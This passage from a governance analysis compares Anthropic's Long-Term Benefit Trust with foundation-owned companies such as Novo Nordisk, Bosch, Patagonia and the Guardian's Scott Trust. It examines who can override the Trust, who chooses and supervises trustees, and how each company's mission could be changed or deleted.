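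The Patagonia Purpose Trust is a weaker test. Its 2% stake would be worth about $60 million at Fortune's valuation, which is a larger stake than Anthropic's Trust has. Patagonia is also the Chouinards' life's work, and their reputation is tied to it. The trust is four years old, so nobody can yet know how trustees who never met the founder will run it.

### Research on foundation-owned companies

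Most of the statistical evidence on steward-ownership comes from Denmark, where industrial foundations are common enough for researchers to compare their companies with others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and replaced managers less often than other companies, carried less debt and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Advocates of steward-ownership often cite a finding from this line of research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

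Ownership alone almost certainly doesn't explain the whole gap. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the many businesses that fail in their first few years never enter the foundation group. A foundation whose articles forbid a sale also keeps its company from disappearing in a merger, which can count as a failure to survive even when shareholders profit greatly. Low debt may also reflect caution that predates the foundation.

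Low management turnover can be good or bad. Novo Nordisk had only two chief executives between 2000 and 2025, which looked like patience for most of that time, but the 2025 dispute made it look more like slowness.

Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that those with more "managerial distance" performed better financially. Managerial distance is the degree to which a foundation's board resembles an outside owner, with a role separate from that of the company's board and a focus on the company's profitability. The study cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that successful companies grow large and then adopt more formal, separate boards.

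By this measure, Novo Nordisk moved in the wrong direction in 2025, when the Foundation's chair also became chair of the company. Anthropic's Trust only partly fits what Hansmann and Thomsen describe, because its trustees are separate from the company's board but are not there to concentrate on profitability.

The Danish results are a poor guide to how the Trust will perform. Industrial foundations typically own a large part of their companies' capital and depend on it for income, so the research cannot separate the effect of holding votes for a purpose from the effect of having a lot of money at stake. Bosch would be a better comparison, but it is a single company. The Trust also exists to influence how safely Anthropic develops AI, which the studies' measures of survival, debt, turnover and financial returns don't capture.

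## Who can change each arrangement, and who supervises the trustees

The Trust's influence over how Anthropic develops AI depends on powers that can be taken away. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers included in the arrangement a way to remove them, and the listing has since changed who can use it.

### The supermajority provision

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this third way "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees, and said the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

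They gave no figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). A change to the Trust's rights needed one of two things:

- 75% of all the votes that stockholders could cast on general matters; or
- separate majorities of the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round) and the rest of the voting preferred stock.

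In November 2025 the stockholder threshold rose from 75% to 85%. Nonvoting stock did not count, which excluded Amazon and Google. Stein-Perlman also noted that such a change to the charter needed approval from 75% of the board. On a board of five that means four directors, so two who sided with the Trust could have blocked it.

This is hard to reconcile with a failsafe that stockholders can use on their own. The failsafe is probably somewhere other than the charter. loops read the version of the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found a clause for turning the Class T share into ordinary stock, but it requires the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. Nothing else in that charter let stockholders override the Trust, so loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which governs the trustees.

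In early October 2026 the trust agreement and a separate Voting Agreement were still secret. The Trust appears to be a party to the Voting Agreement, which might restrict whom it can put on the board. loops urged Anthropic to publish both and thought the listing might lead to their release. Two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the Trust opaque. It also said the Trust could stop company decisions, but the Trust has no veto. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, describes the Trust's powers, but how easily somebody could remove those powers depends on the exact wording of the agreement.

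### Is the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman made his main criticism before he had the charter. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. A check on profit-seeking matters most when it stops something stockholders want, but if they can remove the check, it works only with their permission. He argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter reassured him somewhat, and he wrote that its protections were consistent with a real attempt to make the Trust independent.

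Morley and colleagues argue that the failsafe is justified because the Trust is new and nobody knows how it will behave. Five people who choose their own successors might turn out to be foolish, or come under the influence of a competitor or a government, and without some override Anthropic would be stuck with them. A threshold of 75% or 85% also makes casual use unlikely. At a large listed company, shareholders would rarely cast 85% of all votes at a meeting, let alone cast them the same way. But Anthropic was still private at the time, and a few large shareholders can agree much more easily than thousands of small ones.

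### What the listing changed

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the seven co-founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. This led to the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. The listing also introduced Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights and carries a vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI summarises as "specified protections". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

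If so, the power to override the Trust has moved from investors to insiders. If the old 85% rule still applied to the general vote, nobody could reach 85% without the founders, and the founders would need 34.9 of the Class A holders' 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They would have to persuade many outside investors that the Trust had gone wrong. If the employees' agreement is enough instead, the founders only have to persuade their own staff.

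On these terms, Stein-Perlman's worry looks wrong about ordinary investors, who cannot change the Trust without the founders, and partly right about insiders. But "powerless" is still too strong, because the founders cannot use the override quietly at a listed company, and the directors elected by the Trust would still be in office and able to act while the founders gathered support.

The lawyers' defence has held up less well, because they presented the failsafe as a protection for stockholders, and most stockholders now seem to have little part in it. A better defence today would be that the founders and staff know the company well and would quickly notice if the trustees strayed from their purpose. But the founders run the company that hires the staff, and both groups own a lot of stock, so they might well be on the same side in a dispute about slowing Anthropic down for safety.

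Control changes again once fewer than three founders remain and the Class F share lapses. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. American companies once used staggered terms like these to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. Public shareholders would decide the three seats that the Trust does not fill, but they could probably change only about one of them a year. If overruling the Trust requires the Class F share, the Trust would also become harder to remove at the same time as the founders stopped supervising it.

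Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, even if somebody with no commitment to the mission came to hold the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees, and who can sue them

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, ordinary directors answer to the stockholders who elect them, and companies often pay them in stock. Little of this applies to the trustees. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have elected one another to one-year terms. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the decision. Because terms are short, four trustees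 can remove a fifth fairly quickly, but short terms don't check a group of trustees who are all content with one another. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, though they can receive a fee for their work.

According to Lichtenberg, the Trust had four trustees and one empty seat in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic's prospectus puts AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, was one of the original trustees but left in April 2024. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like a good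 governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, joined the Trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become an executive at Anthropic. This doesn't mean he did anything wrong as a trustee. But a trustee who may want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its management. Executives also normally receive stock, so the prospect of a job brings back some of the financial interest that the Trust's design removes. Many governments make departing officials wait a year or two before working for companies they regulated, and the same rule would help the Trust. At Bosch, people tend to move the other way, from management to the Industrietreuhand, so they may end up judging their own past decisions.

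The trustees' legal duties are another possible check. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name somebody else to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of its equity for long enough. A court would only make the trustees follow the agreement, so this power is not a second override.

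The company and its stockholders are still an odd choice of enforcers. The company would have to sue through its board, and the trustees are entitled to elect the majority of that board. The stockholders have the financial interest that the Trust exists to counterbalance. The people who might be harmed by careless AI development cannot sue, although Anthropic says it created the Trust on their behalf. American state attorneys general do not supervise noncharitable purpose trusts as they do charities.

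### Supervision of the older bodies

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has the strongest outside supervisor of the five. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency that oversees industrial foundations, can demand information, order an investigation and, in serious cases, remove a board member. The Foundation needs the authority's permission to change its articles, including the one against selling its A shares. The authority checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its own articles, but it does not judge business decisions such as the Foundation's replacement of most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025.

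German states supervise foundations too, but not the Robert Bosch Stiftung, because in law it is a limited company. The tax office checks that the Stiftung uses its money for charitable purposes, and the Stiftung would lose its tax privileges if it did not. The Industrietreuhand, which has the votes and so controls Bosch, is not a charity and has no public supervisor. Its partners choose new partners, much as Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees, so the arrangement depends heavily on the partners' character.

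Patagonia's trust has a protector, a person or committee appointed under the trust deed to make sure the trustees keep to the trust's purpose. The protector does part of the job that the stockholders and the company do at Anthropic. The protector's independence depends on who can appoint and dismiss them, but the deed is private. That independence hardly matters while the Chouinard family guides the trust, because the founders can say what they intended.

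The Scott Trust's directors choose their own successors and are also its shareholders, so nobody above them can hold them accountable. In 2008 they designed the company's constitution so that nobody, including themselves, could alter its central purpose.

### The sale of the Observer

That purpose is to secure the Guardian's independence in perpetuity. It does not mention the Observer, the Sunday newspaper the Guardian bought in 1993.

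When Guardian Media Group proposed to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media in 2024, many journalists at both papers saw it as a betrayal. They argued that the Scott Trust had taken responsibility for the Observer as well as the Guardian, and that a small, young, loss-making company was a risky owner for the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. Their two-day strike in early December did not change the outcome. The Scott Trust answered that the sale would bring the Observer £25 million in new investment and secure its future as a liberal newspaper. The trust also invested £5 million in Tortoise and took a 9% stake.

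The staff had a reasonable moral case, but the wording of the Scott Trust's objects supported its position. Promoting liberal journalism in general is only its subsidiary object, so if the directors honestly thought the Guardian would be stronger without the Observer, their purpose favoured selling it.

A company's purpose protects only the things it specifies, and Anthropic's doesn't specify any product, safety practice or limit on what its models may do. Those decisions are left to the judgment of whoever is in charge. Trustees could support the early release of a powerful model if they thought it would benefit humanity in the long term, or oppose it if they thought it wouldn't, and either position would be consistent with the purpose.

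### An attempt to delete the mission

To remove a company's mission altogether, people inside it would have to change its most important statement of purpose. At the Guardian, Bosch and Novo Nordisk that statement binds the controlling body, while at Patagonia and Anthropic it is also in the company's own charter.

| Company | Whose consent the change needs | Who could sue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian Media Group | All five shareholder-directors of the Scott Trust | Realistically, only one of the five |
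| Robert Bosch GmbH | The partners of the Industrietreuhand | A dissenting partner; the Stiftung or the family, as shareholders of Bosch |
| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board and the Danish authorities | The Danish Business Authority can intervene itself |
| Patagonia | The Patagonia Purpose Trust and the Holdfast Collective | The Holdfast Collective; the trust protector |
| Anthropic | A majority of the board and of the general vote, and possibly the employees | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

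The Scott Trust's five members could change its purpose if they all agreed, because British company law lets a company's members change even an entrenched clause by unanimous agreement. Any one member could block the change, but if all five agreed, probably no one else would have standing to object.

At Bosch, the Industrietreuhand holds 93% of the votes, more than the three-quarters that German law requires to change a limited company's articles. The Stiftung owns 94% of the capital but could not vote against a change, though as a shareholder it could challenge an unlawful resolution in court.

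Novo Nordisk's own articles add a second layer of protection by committing it to act in a financially, environmentally and socially responsible way. Deleting that commitment would require two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. The Foundation has enough votes but only 28.1% of the capital, so it could block the change but would need other shareholders' support to pass it.

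Patagonia registered as a benefit corporation under California law in 2012. That law requires two-thirds of every class of shares, including shares that normally have no vote, to approve the removal of the company's public benefit. The Holdfast Collective, which owns all the nonvoting stock and receives Patagonia's profits, should therefore be able to block the removal even if the Patagonia Purpose Trust agreed to it.

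Anthropic's mission may be easier to remove than its Trust. Delaware law once required two-thirds of the votes to remove a public benefit from a company's charter, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more. The board would first have to propose the change. On a full board, the three directors elected by the general vote would need one of the Trust's four directors to join them. The founders' 50.1% of the stockholder vote would then be enough to approve it.

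In 2024, Stein-Perlman found high thresholds for changing the parts of the charter on the Class T stock and on amendments, but he did not list the mission among those parts. The employees would be an extra obstacle to deleting the mission if it is one of the limited matters on which Class E stock carries a vote. The trustees could also replace any director who seemed likely to support the deletion, if they learned of the plan in time.

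Delaware lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' duty to balance the three interests if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a company as large as Anthropic, the lower figure is $2 million, which many investors could afford. But they could rely on the mission in such a suit only while it was still in the charter.

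A company's mission is in more realistic danger of being reworded than deleted, and Anthropic has already reworded its mission once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this phrase with humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording probably better describes what the founders care about, but it is harder to test, because a director can defend almost any decision by appealing to benefits far enough in the future.
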